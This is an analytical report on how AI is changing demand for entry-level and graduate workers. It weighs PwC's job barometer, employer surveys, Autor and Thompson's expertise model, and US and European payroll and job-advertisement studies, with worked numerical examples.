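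This matters most for PwC's second result. Among the most exposed occupations, entry-level advertisements grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025 for "seniorised" roles, which require these new senior skills, and fell by 10% for the rest. PwC calls the seniorised roles "thriving" in its executive summary. But growth makes a role more likely to count as seniorised, so part of the gap would appear even if senior skills did not affect hiring.

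The gap between 52% and 7% is less vulnerable to this problem, though it may have another cause. Exposed occupations probably have more advertisements for experienced workers, which lets more skills reach 50 mentions. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that in driving, for instance, only 0.5% of advertisements are for senior positions. PwC acknowledges that a skill is more likely to appear in the larger group of advertisements, but considers the effect on its result small.

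### What employers want from new graduates

The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), a US association of university careers services and recruiters, surveyed 185 employers in February and March 2026. NACE's *Demand for AI Skills in Entry-level Jobs Nearly Triples Since Fall 2025* reports that more than a third of these employers' entry-level jobs required AI skills.

The growth is probably smaller than that title suggests. The earlier figure was 13.3%, and Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026) describes it as a share of all the employers' jobs, not only entry-level ones. The surveys also covered different groups. Only NACE members took part in the autumn survey, while NACE's *Job Outlook 2026* (2026) shows that 43 of the 185 employers in the spring survey were not members.

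The share of entry-level job descriptions that mention AI skills, a better comparison, rose from 10.5% to 16.5%, according to the spring survey slides for NACE's *Job Outlook* (2026). If 35% of entry-level jobs require AI skills but only 16.5% of descriptions mention them, these employers leave more than half of those requirements out of their advertisements. Yet only 28% of employers said they were looking for early-career candidates who could use AI, and 42.5% said they were not. Some may expect graduates to learn to use AI on the job.

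A larger survey by the polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which works on higher education, asked 2,500 US employers what they look for in entry-level staff. NPR's *Job hunting?* (2026) reports that 83% called communication "very important" and 68% critical thinking, compared with 30% for the ability to use AI tools. Nearly half found it difficult to hire beginners who think critically. Palmer's *In AI Era, Employers Want Workers With Human Skills* (2026) reports that 68% of the surveyed employers said AI had affected the skills they look for.

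These answers fit the idea that employers want beginners who can judge AI's output, but they don't show that the bar has risen. Employers probably valued communication just as much before ChatGPT. More employers also said AI had increased their entry-level hiring (34%) than said it had reduced it (23%). But the survey counts employers, so a small firm that hired one more person could count as much as a large one that hired 1,000 fewer.

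### A degree without experience

Education requirements for software developers hardly changed while junior jobs became scarcer, so a study that looked only at degrees would have found almost no change in what employers wanted. In the data that Westby and colleagues used, 55.1% of advertisements asked for at least a bachelor's degree in October 2022 and 54.3% did a year later.

New graduates don't qualify for a job that requires a degree and four years of experience. Someone without a degree can study for one, but people usually get experience by being hired. Demand for graduates as a group can therefore hold steady or rise while demand for new graduates falls. In the Gallup survey, 68% of employers preferred to hire people with a bachelor's degree, but this helps new graduates little if those employers also want several years of experience.

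The average experience that job advertisements require is a poor guide to how many jobs are closed to beginners. In a group of ten jobs, if one employer goes from requiring no experience to requiring three years, the average rises by 0.3 years and new graduates have one fewer job open to them. The average rises by the same amount if three employers go from requiring seven years to requiring eight, but this doesn't change the number of jobs open to new graduates. The share of advertisements that accept people with no experience would be a better measure.

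Employers may also be more flexible about experience than their advertisements suggest. Around a third of software advertisements don't specify years of experience, and some employers will interview a strong applicant who falls short of the stated requirements. An internship may count as experience, and in the United States nearly all the employers in NACE's spring survey valued internships. Payroll records are therefore a better guide than advertisements to whether young people are losing work.

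If firms do hire fewer beginners, the effects could last well beyond the slump. Westby and colleagues cite research showing that people who graduate into a weak labour market can earn less for many years. Firms may also suffer, because most future senior developers will come from today's junior ones. But a firm that trains a beginner may lose them to a competitor once they have four years of experience, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

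## When AI takes over part of a job, does the rest need more expertise or less?

Two jobs can lose the same share of their tasks to AI, yet one may then need more expertise and the other less. When AI does the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. When it does the hard ones, people who couldn't do the job before may now be able to. Autor and Thompson predict that pay will rise and employment will fall when a job loses its easy tasks, and the reverse when it loses its hard ones. Four decades of US data support the prediction about pay and, less firmly, the one about employment. The early evidence on AI supports only the prediction about pay.

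### A job with four tasks

Suppose a job consists of four tasks that take equal time and require expertise of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on some scale. The average is 5.

| Tasks AI takes over | Tasks that remain | Average expertise | Hardest remaining task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 8 |
| The two easiest | 6, 8 | 7 | 8 |
| The hardest | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 6 |
| The two hardest | 2, 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The two in the middle | 2, 8 | 5 | 8 |

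AI takes over half the job in three of these cases, so a simple exposure score would be the same for all three. But the average expertise ends up at 7, 3 or 5.

Autor and Thompson assume that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines can't. Professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation. On a scale from 0 to 1, let $e$ be a worker's expertise, $\phi$ the expertise that the occupation's hardest task requires, and $I$ the level up to which machines can do expert tasks. The worker can do the job if

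$$\max(e, I) \ge \phi.$$

Either the worker has the necessary expertise or machines have made it unnecessary.

In an occupation where $\phi$ is 0.6, machines take over more of the easier expert tasks as $I$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. People still need expertise of 0.6 to enter, but each worker produces more, so pay rises. When $I$ reaches 0.6, machines take over the hardest task too. Almost anyone can do the remaining work, such as packing light boxes or greeting customers. New workers come in, and pay drops to the level of other unskilled jobs. Employment jumps, then slowly declines as machines advance further and workers move to occupations that have opened up more recently.

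In this model, automation can benefit an occupation for years and then suddenly hurt it. If pay is rising because AI has taken over a job's easy tasks, that may only mean AI can't yet do the hardest one.

In the model, workers qualify only if they can do the job's hardest task, which is a stricter rule than the one in the four-task example. When AI takes over the two easiest tasks, the average rises from 5 to 7, but the hardest task is still an 8, so everyone who could do the job before still qualifies. Employment in such an occupation stays constant in the model and falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. In their analysis of real data, Autor and Thompson use the average instead of the hardest task. In practice, the pool of suitable workers could still shrink, because beginners often start with the easy tasks and learn the hard ones later.

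The model's predictions also depend on the assumption that when an occupation's work becomes cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that total spending on it rises. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another plausible explanation for falling employment, which is that fewer, more productive workers can already do all the work customers want.

### Measuring expertise by counting words

Specialists develop short words for things they often discuss, such as "elasticity" in economics, and other people rarely use these words. Autor and Thompson therefore treat a word as a sign of expertise if it is rare and appears mostly in one subject. "Pernicious" is also rare, but writers use it in law, medicine and journalism, so it is a weaker sign of expertise.

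They took their word counts from 60,000 samples of text that American pupils and students read. A word's score is

$$100 - 10\,(\log_{10} U + 4),$$

where $U$ is the number of times the word appears per million words, with a reduction for words that appear in few subjects. "Color" scores 39 and "luminance" scores 69.5. A task's score is the average for the words in its official description, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

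With this method, nobody has to judge a task's difficulty, but some of the results are odd. "Mop" looked like an expert word because school texts seldom mention it, so the researchers adjusted the scores using a list of 3,000 words that most American nine-year-olds know. Even then, dental assistants score higher than computer scientists. Executives' scores are too low because official descriptions of their work use plain phrases such as "prepare plans". These errors matter less when comparing an occupation with itself over time, since a description that was vague in 1977 was probably still vague in 2018.

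### Four decades of computers

Autor and Thompson compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 for 303 US occupations. Because the lists describe similar tasks in different words, the researchers used a language model to match tasks by meaning and identify which had disappeared, which remained and which were new. By 2018, for example, file clerks no longer punched data into cards, but they still sorted incoming documents.

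The table shows how these changes relate to pay and employment, compared with other occupations. The percentages are exact conversions of the paper's logarithms.

| Change in an occupation over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5.0% |
| Number of tasks grows by 10% | +3.4% | +15% |

Pay tends to be higher both when an occupation gains tasks and when its tasks get harder, but employment tends to rise with more tasks and fall with harder ones. The proposed explanation is that new tasks give an occupation more work to do, while harder tasks reduce the number of people who can do it.

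Changes in the expertise a job requires have a statistically clear but weak relationship with pay growth. They account for only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remain after allowing for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation, so they are a poor guide to how pay will change in any particular job.

The researchers' main example compares two kinds of clerk whose work computers changed heavily.

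| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers could take over | Recording transactions, reconciling bank statements | Checking stock against specifications, computing prices |
| Tasks that remained | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, weighing and shelving stock |
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
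| Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay after inflation, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980 and about a third less in 2018. The theory predicts this reversal, but other things changed too. Online shopping, for example, would have created warehouse jobs regardless of how computers changed the clerks' tasks.

For better evidence of cause and effect, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which computers were most likely to take over. They calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if it lost every routine task it had in 1977. It would rise in some occupations and fall in others. Pay grew about 5% more per decade in occupations where the predicted change was one standard deviation higher.

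The same test gives a less convincing result for employment. Across all 300 occupations, the predicted change in expertise had no clear effect. The researchers then dropped four occupations in which employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators and two groups of factory machine operators. Without them, a predicted rise in expertise of one standard deviation was associated with a 15% fall in employment per decade. The model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do, and these four may have kept very few. Excluding them makes the pattern easier to see, but it also removes the cases in which automation did the most damage.

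### Early evidence on AI

Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) tested whether this idea holds for AI, using hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries. Advertisements for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by an average of 6.1% after ChatGPT's release, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026).

Pay rose in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the specialised ones, as with junior software engineers. In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink explained that the comparison is between jobs with the same number of tasks exposed to AI, and he called the evidence "early". The difference also seems small. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*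 (2026) describes pay as "slightly higher" over two and a half years in jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed.

The results for employment fit Autor and Thompson's theory less well. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of research on exposure, reports that automation predicted job losses only when it lowered the expertise a job requires. The theory predicts that employment in these jobs will grow because more people can do them.

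Timing could explain part of this. An employer can stop advertising a job within a week, but people may need years to notice that it has become easier and move into it.

Demand could be another reason. Jobs grow only if customers buy enough of the cheaper work, and according to Klein Teeselink, economists know little about which kinds of work would attract that many extra customers.

Employers may also be advertising fewer jobs because they don't know what AI will be able to do in a few years. King's College London gives this as a likely reason why job advertisements fell more in countries with strict employment protection, where dismissing people later is harder. But *AI Exposure Scores* describes the difference between countries as only suggestive.

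In Germany, Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt found that experts gained from AI between 2017 and 2023, while non-experts often lost. This fits the idea that AI makes expertise more valuable, but it doesn't directly test Autor and Thompson's theory, in which experts lose if AI takes over their hardest tasks. Most of the period also came before ChatGPT, so the results may be weak evidence about generative AI.

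### PwC's two classes of jobs

PwC applied the theory in its 2026 jobs barometer, using Klein Teeselink and Carey's data on expertise to sort 380 occupations into three groups.

| Group | Effect of AI | Occupations | Share of advertised jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalised | Leaves people with more expert tasks | 74 | 22% | Radiologists, recruiters, air traffic controllers |
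| Democratised | Leaves people with less expert tasks | 125 | 52% | Software developers, loan officers, finance managers |
| Low exposure | Can do few of the tasks | 181 | 26% | Chefs, construction workers, mechanics |

PwC writes that 52% of jobs "are being" democratised, but it classifies jobs by which tasks AI could do. The figure isn't evidence that employers have given those tasks to AI, or that they now accept less qualified applicants.

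Between 2021 and 2025, advertised pay in six countries rose by 37% in professionalised jobs and 26% in democratised jobs. PwC describes this as 42% faster growth, which is correct but easy to misread. If both groups had started at the same pay, advertised pay would have been about 9% higher in professionalised jobs by 2025.

Advertisements for professionalised jobs also listed 68% more skills in 2025 than in 2018, compared with 33% more for democratised jobs. If these figures count every skill in every advertisement, much of the increase comes from growth in the number of advertisements, which was 39% for professionalised jobs and 17% for democratised ones. The number of skills per advertisement would then have risen by about 21% and 14%, respectively.

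Advertisements grew faster for the jobs that AI makes harder, the opposite of what Autor and Thompson predict for employment. Childcare manager, a democratised job that PwC presents as an exception, fits Autor and Thompson's theory better. Advertisements for childcare managers have more than doubled since 2019, while pay has risen by only 8%.

The two accounts also disagree about which parts of accounting clerks' work computers took over, though both say that this reduced the number of clerks. PwC argues that spreadsheets took over the more challenging parts, which democratised the job. Autor and Thompson argue that computers took over the easier parts, so the job required more expertise and pay rose. If researchers can classify the same occupation either way, they can't use falling employment to work out which theory is right. The rise in clerks' pay supports Autor and Thompson's version.

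PwC has a commercial interest in how companies respond to these findings. The barometer's senior advisers include partners who sell advice on AI and workforce change. The barometer also recommends that companies redesign work, not just automate tasks, and PwC offers work redesign as a service.

### How reliable are the scores?

A small disagreement about one task's score can move a job from one class to the other. Suppose AI takes over the task that scored 4 in the job with four tasks. The average score rises from 5 to 5.3, so the job now requires more expertise. Now suppose another rater agrees about the other three tasks and about what AI can do, but gives this task a 6. The average then falls from 5.5 to 5.3, so the job now requires less expertise.

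Researchers increasingly use language models to grade tasks, since there are far too many to grade by hand. Autor and Thompson had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sort tasks into routine and other types for their test of cause and effect, though they did not use a language model to score expertise. They checked 100 of its answers and agreed with 89. PwC left 40 occupations out of its classification because the data for ranking their expertise were too poor.

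One remedy is to have several models grade the same tasks and include their disagreement in the final margin of error, as *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) does for labour-market estimates. This would show which occupations change class depending on which model rates them. It wouldn't reveal errors that all the models share, such as a tendency to rate office work as more expert than skilled manual work. Researchers could look for those by comparing the scores with how long people take to learn each task.

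### Tasks that are hard to separate

Averaging also treats tasks as independent. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out that AI can affect two occupations with the same average exposure differently if their tasks form a chain or if one task is a bottleneck for the rest.

Suppose an insurance clerk handles a claim in four steps of ten minutes each: reading the form, checking the policy, calculating the payment and writing to the customer. If AI takes over two of these steps, the clerk saves 20 minutes but spends six minutes reviewing the work each time AI hands it back. If AI reads the form and calculates the payment, the clerk has to review its work twice and saves eight minutes overall. If AI checks the policy and calculates the payment, the clerk can review both steps together because they are consecutive, and saves 14 minutes.

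Employers can also divide the remaining work differently. *AI Exposure Scores* describes a model in which AI carries out consecutive steps and firms regroup the others into new jobs. Suppose AI takes over the two middle tasks in the four-task job, leaving those that scored 2 and 8. The average score of the remaining tasks would still be 5, even if an employer gave the hard task to a few specialists and the easy one to assistants. The specialists would need as much expertise as before, and the assistants would need very little.

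Autor and Thompson assume that each worker must do all the remaining tasks, which rules this out. The assumption is reasonable where splitting the work would cause mistakes or delays, as with the traveller's receipts. It is less reasonable over several years, when a firm has time to reorganise.

### New tasks and checking AI's work

The model describes what happens when tasks disappear, but not when new ones are added. In their data analysis, Autor and Thompson treat additions as the reverse of removals, so an occupation counts as requiring more expertise if it gains hard tasks. Of the tasks that occupations gained between 1977 and 2018, 77% were "abstract", such as analysis and problem solving, and 17% were routine. Pay rose more where the new tasks were harder. The effect on employment was too uncertain to show whether new tasks follow the theory.

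New work may preserve the value of expertise even when machines take over old work. *What makes new work different from more work?*, from the newsletter mitstonecenter, summarises research by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, who find that new kinds of work pay more because few people have the expertise to do them. In one of their examples, building factories in the United States during the Second World War seems to have helped local workers move into better-paid, more expert jobs. Classifying jobs only by their current tasks would miss such changes.

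US employers have been asking software developers for more experience. King's College London and PwC both treat software development as work in which AI takes over the expert tasks, which should lead employers to ask for less. The slump in technology hiring may be part of the reason, but developers may also have gained the difficult new task of checking code that AI has written.

Klein Teeselink told Singh that he no longer writes code for his own research and only checks what AI produces. He expects the amount of code to grow enormously and thinks software engineers' knowledge will be valuable for finding its weaknesses. In the four-task job, suppose AI takes over the task that scored 8 but someone must now check its work, which also requires expertise of 8. The average expertise required returns to 5, and the job is as hard to enter as before. If the employer decides not to check, the average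 falls to 4 and people with less expertise can apply. Forecasts of pay inequality from this kind of model therefore depend partly on how much checking the forecaster assumes employers will want.

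## Is hiring moving towards or away from high-education occupations?

Since 2022, employers in the United States and Europe have shifted job advertisements away from the occupations most exposed to AI, many of which employ mostly graduates. On US payrolls, the losses are concentrated among workers in their early twenties. Graduates as a whole have not clearly lost work. Researchers disagree about how much of the shift AI caused, partly because it began before ChatGPT.

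### Exposure and education

Anthropic has built an exposure measure that combines what AI could do with what people already use it for. It starts with tasks that a language model could make at least twice as fast, and counts those that appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. Automated use counts fully, and use in which a person works alongside the model counts half. An occupation's score also depends on how much time its workers spend on these tasks. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, while about 30% of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, score zero.

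Just before ChatGPT's release, people with graduate degrees made up 17.4% of the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and 4.5% of those with an exposure score of zero. Other measures show a similar pattern. Pew Research Center reported in 2023 that 7% of US workers with at least a bachelor's degree were in the least exposed jobs, compared with a third of those with only a high school diploma. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) found higher exposure in high-education jobs regardless of workers' gender or race.

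There are exceptions in both directions. Customer service representatives have the second-highest score on Anthropic's measure, and data entry keyers are close behind at 67%, though neither job usually requires a degree. Some jobs that do require one are less exposed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists therapists, mental health social workers and lawyers among the jobs with relatively low exposure even though they can be done remotely. But PwC's score puts lawyers near the top, so which jobs are exceptions depends on the measure.

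The answer also depends on the kind of AI. *The OECD AI exposure measure* finds that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. If robots improved as quickly as chatbots have, exposure might no longer rise with education.

Hiring for exposed occupations can fall without hiring for graduates falling. Suppose exposed occupations have 100 advertisements, 60 for accountants and 40 for call-centre staff. If call centres halve their hiring, advertisements in exposed occupations fall by 20%, even though advertisements for accountants have not changed. This concern is realistic because *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that the most exposed occupations have middling pay rather than the highest.

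### Fewer advertisements for exposed jobs

Dodini and Smith, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared Texas job advertisements for occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same industry. Relative to the period before ChatGPT, an occupation with a 10-percentage-point higher share of tasks that AI can automate had about 5% fewer advertisements by the end of 2023 and 8% fewer by early 2025. Results for the whole United States were similar.

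Ten points is a large difference, since their figures imply that AI can automate only about 4% of the tasks in an average advertised job. They calculate that exposure to generative AI reduced total advertisements in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. This calculation seems to assume that AI had no effect on advertisements for jobs without automatable tasks. If employers spent some of their savings on hiring for those jobs, the total fell by less than they calculate.

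Among Texas firms that advertised jobs throughout the period, those more exposed to AI posted 8% to 9% fewer advertisements by early 2026, so new companies that need fewer people don't explain the decline. The more exposed firms also shifted their remaining advertisements towards jobs that AI is less able to automate.

Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, found a similar shift in most EU countries. The share of online job advertisements fell most for software developers, database specialists, sales and marketing professionals and client information workers. It rose for engineering technicians, machinery mechanics, construction trades and transport workers. An occupation's share can fall even when its number of advertisements rises. If advertisements for developers rise from 50 to 52 while the total rises from 1,000 to 1,100, their share falls from 5% to 4.7%.

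Occupations that people usually enter through vocational training made up more than 36% of EU job advertisements in 2019. Their share fell below 33% by mid-2022 and was back above 36% by early 2025. Cedefop notes that this rise coincided with the spread of generative AI, but also with the recovery of construction and manufacturing from the pandemic. A temporary surge in hiring of office and digital workers during the pandemic could also explain the return to the 2019 level.

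### Young workers on company payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed employment at each age.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young workers in exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, there would now be 110 of them for every 100 in 2022. There are 89, which is 19% fewer:

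$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} = 0.19.$$

About half of this gap comes from a fall in exposed jobs, and the rest from growth in other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

Employment of young workers fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. The employment losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. In occupations with one standard deviation more of this kind of use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10% lower. Occupations where people mainly use Claude to help with their own work had no such decline. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump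 in office hiring would not obviously depend on how people use a chatbot.

The 19% figure is based on ADP's clients, which are larger than most US firms, so it may not apply to the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with 2022 to 2024 data from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The figures below show how much faster or slower employment of young workers grew in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

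| Sector | ADP | Government survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources agree on the offices where many graduates start their careers, but disagree on schools, hospitals and government. The survey's overall gap of 2 points is too small to distinguish from zero. A change in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may explain part of the disagreement.

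Anthropic found weaker signs of the same decline in a different government survey. Relative to unexposed occupations, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, but this was only just statistically significant. Some of those who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to education. Unemployment among workers in exposed occupations did not rise measurably.

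Evidence from France and Canada differs. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was reducing youth hiring.

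### Little sign of a wider fall

*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a note from the US Federal Reserve Board, examined how many jobs firms advertised after adopting AI. It used Lightcast data on job advertisements from about a million firms between September 2023 and November 2025, and measured adoption by the share of a firm's earlier advertisements that required AI or machine-learning skills. Firms with higher adoption did not post fewer jobs afterwards. Liu and Webber found small increases, but they don't claim that AI caused them. If it had, it would have raised total advertisements in 2025 by between 0.04% and 0.13%. A comparison of 72 industries, using a government survey of AI use, also found no decline.

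This is evidence against a general fall in hiring at firms that use AI. As Liu and Webber acknowledge, it does not show which occupations those firms hire for.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tracks employment in the occupations with the highest and lowest scores for how well Microsoft's Copilot can help with the work. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by 4% in the 38 high-scoring occupations, to 8.6 million, and fell by 1% in the 35 low-scoring ones, to 3.9 million.

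However, much of that period came before ChatGPT. The paper's yearly figures imply that from 2022 to 2024, employment grew by about 2% in the high-scoring occupations and 6% in the low-scoring ones, so which group did better depends on the starting year. Employment changes also varied widely among the high-scoring occupations. Over the full five years, employment fell by half for telemarketers and by a third for proofreaders, but rose by more than a quarter for market research analysts and personal financial advisers.

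Pew Research Center provides the most direct comparison of workers with and without degrees. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) compares US employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out the pandemic years. AI exposure scores ranged from 0 to 3.5, with carpenters at 0.80, bank tellers at 1.64 and accountants at 3.09 (*Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds*, 2026).

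*Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026) gives the results by education. Each figure is the change in employment associated with one more point of exposure.

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, including associate degrees | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% | +0.7% |

Graduate employment grew about as fast in exposed occupations as in others, with no statistically significant difference. The losses were among women without a bachelor's degree, who often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. Men without a bachelor's degree gained, but few of them work in exposed jobs.

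These results don't rule out an effect of AI on graduates. Exposed occupations could have grown quickly between 2019 and 2022 and shrunk since, leaving employment higher than before the pandemic. The analysis also combines all ages, so job losses among a small group of young graduates would barely show.

The OECD's *Employment Outlook* (2026) finds limited evidence so far that AI is affecting young workers. It gives more weight to the business cycle and to longer-term shifts in the demand for skills. Youth unemployment has risen among graduates and, in a few member countries, also among young people without degrees.

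### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) uses Lightcast job advertisements and Anthropic's measure of AI exposure, as Dodini and Smith did, but comes to a different conclusion. It follows highly exposed occupations from 2018 and finds that advertisements for them began to fall relative to those for other occupations before 2022. The pace did not clearly change after ChatGPT came out, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. If AI were gradually replacing people in these jobs, one would expect the gap to keep widening.

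The New York Fed also found that within highly exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior jobs moved broadly in parallel. This could still be consistent with the payroll data, because if experienced people apply for junior jobs during a slump, employers can hire fewer 23-year-olds without advertising fewer junior jobs. Software is a partial exception, since junior advertisements there fell faster than senior ones.

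Frank and colleagues approximated the risk of unemployment by dividing the number of people claiming unemployment insurance in each US state and broad occupation group by the number employed. This risk is usually much lower in exposed occupations such as computing than in less exposed ones such as construction. The difference began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and almost vanished in some later quarters. In the most exposed occupations, the risk stopped rising soon after the release.

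Frank and colleagues argue that interest rates could explain this. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When the researchers compared exposed and less exposed occupations without accounting for interest rates, unemployment risk in exposed occupations appeared to rise sharply after the release. Once they allowed for exposed occupations responding differently to interest rates, the apparent effect of AI almost disappeared.

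But this test can't fully separate the two explanations. Interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023 and stayed high for some time, so anything that began to hurt exposed occupations in those years and lasted would appear to follow interest rates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead adjusted their comparison of occupations using pre-2020 estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. This hardly changed their estimate for young workers. Jobs highly exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates on this measure, because the most sensitive jobs include construction. The researchers acknowledge that the measure mostly reflects goods-producing industries and may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Still, the gap for young workers kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is hard to explain if high rates were the main cause.

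The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains more of the early decline. Using firms with records since 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Compared with its average in 2018–19, the relative level was

- about 13 percentage points higher in mid-2020
- roughly the same in November 2022
- about 17 points lower in mid-2026.

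The fall before ChatGPT therefore only reversed the boom, while the fall since then has gone well below the pre-boom level. That the fall began before ChatGPT is thus weaker evidence against an AI effect than it first appears. But a study starting in 2020 or 2021 could overstate AI's effect by including the end of the boom.

From 2022, US firms also had to spread the tax deduction for software developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once, which made developers more expensive to employ in the short term. But neither this change nor the technology slump can explain most of the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computing occupations, their estimate for young workers was almost the same, and when they left out technology firms, it was only slightly smaller.

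Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. People can often do exposed jobs from home, and employers may be less willing to train beginners they rarely see in person. Allowing for remote work reduced the estimated gap for young workers only slightly, from 18 points to between 15 and 17. But Lambert and Schindler, whose study Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, found that remote work accounted for much more of the pattern in data from online professional profiles.

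The two sides disagree less about what happened than their titles suggest. Unemployment insurance records miss most new graduates, who often can't claim benefits because they haven't yet worked, so the records can't confirm or rule out the main finding in the payroll data, that firms stopped hiring beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. The evidence fits a decline that began for other reasons and that AI has probably prolonged for young workers, but nobody has measured how much AI added to it.

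### How the results fit together

Hiring can fall in exposed occupations without falling at the firms that use AI. Imagine a bank that advertises 100 jobs a year.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 40 | 36 | −10% |
| Other occupations | 60 | 64 | +7% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0% |

A study of firms would find no change in this bank's hiring, but a study of occupations would find that advertisements in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the others (0.90 divided by 1.067 is 0.84). Only four of the 100 jobs have moved. The relative fall is larger than the actual fall of 10% because the comparison group grew. Liu and Webber suggest that this kind of shift could reconcile their results with losses in particular occupations.

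It doesn't explain why Dodini and Smith found that exposed firms cut their total job advertisements. Part of the answer is that Liu and Webber's measure misses firms that buy AI without advertising for AI skills, such as an insurer that stops hiring call-centre staff after buying a chatbot. Liu and Webber's data also begin in September 2023, and more than half of the decline that Dodini and Smith measured up to early 2025 had happened by the end of that year.

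Large losses for young workers can also be hard to see in national totals. In the ADP data, the fall in exposed jobs reduced employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 percentage points. This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss equals at most 0.6% of all jobs, while total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Even among young people, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss, and their total employment fell by only 2%.

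Employment changes more slowly than hiring. If an occupation has 1,000 workers, and employers go from replacing all 100 who leave each year to replacing only 90, hiring falls by 10% but employment falls by 1% in the first year. Job advertisements can therefore move away from high-education occupations well before the number of employed graduates changes noticeably.

### Which graduates face weaker demand?

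Hiring of young people at ADP's clients has moved away from high-education occupations, according to the payroll data, which come closest to answering this question. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divided occupations by the share of workers with a college degree. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where more than 70% had a degree, and the occupation's exposure to AI made little difference. In occupations where fewer than 30% had one, employment of young workers grew overall but fell in the most exposed occupations.

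It is less clear that AI is the reason. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fell from 18 points to 9 and was only weakly significant. In the other sample it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer significant. Something else may have reduced demand for young graduates, such as the disruption to their education during the pandemic. In that case the smaller estimates are closer to the truth. But AI may be best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. If so, comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimates are better.

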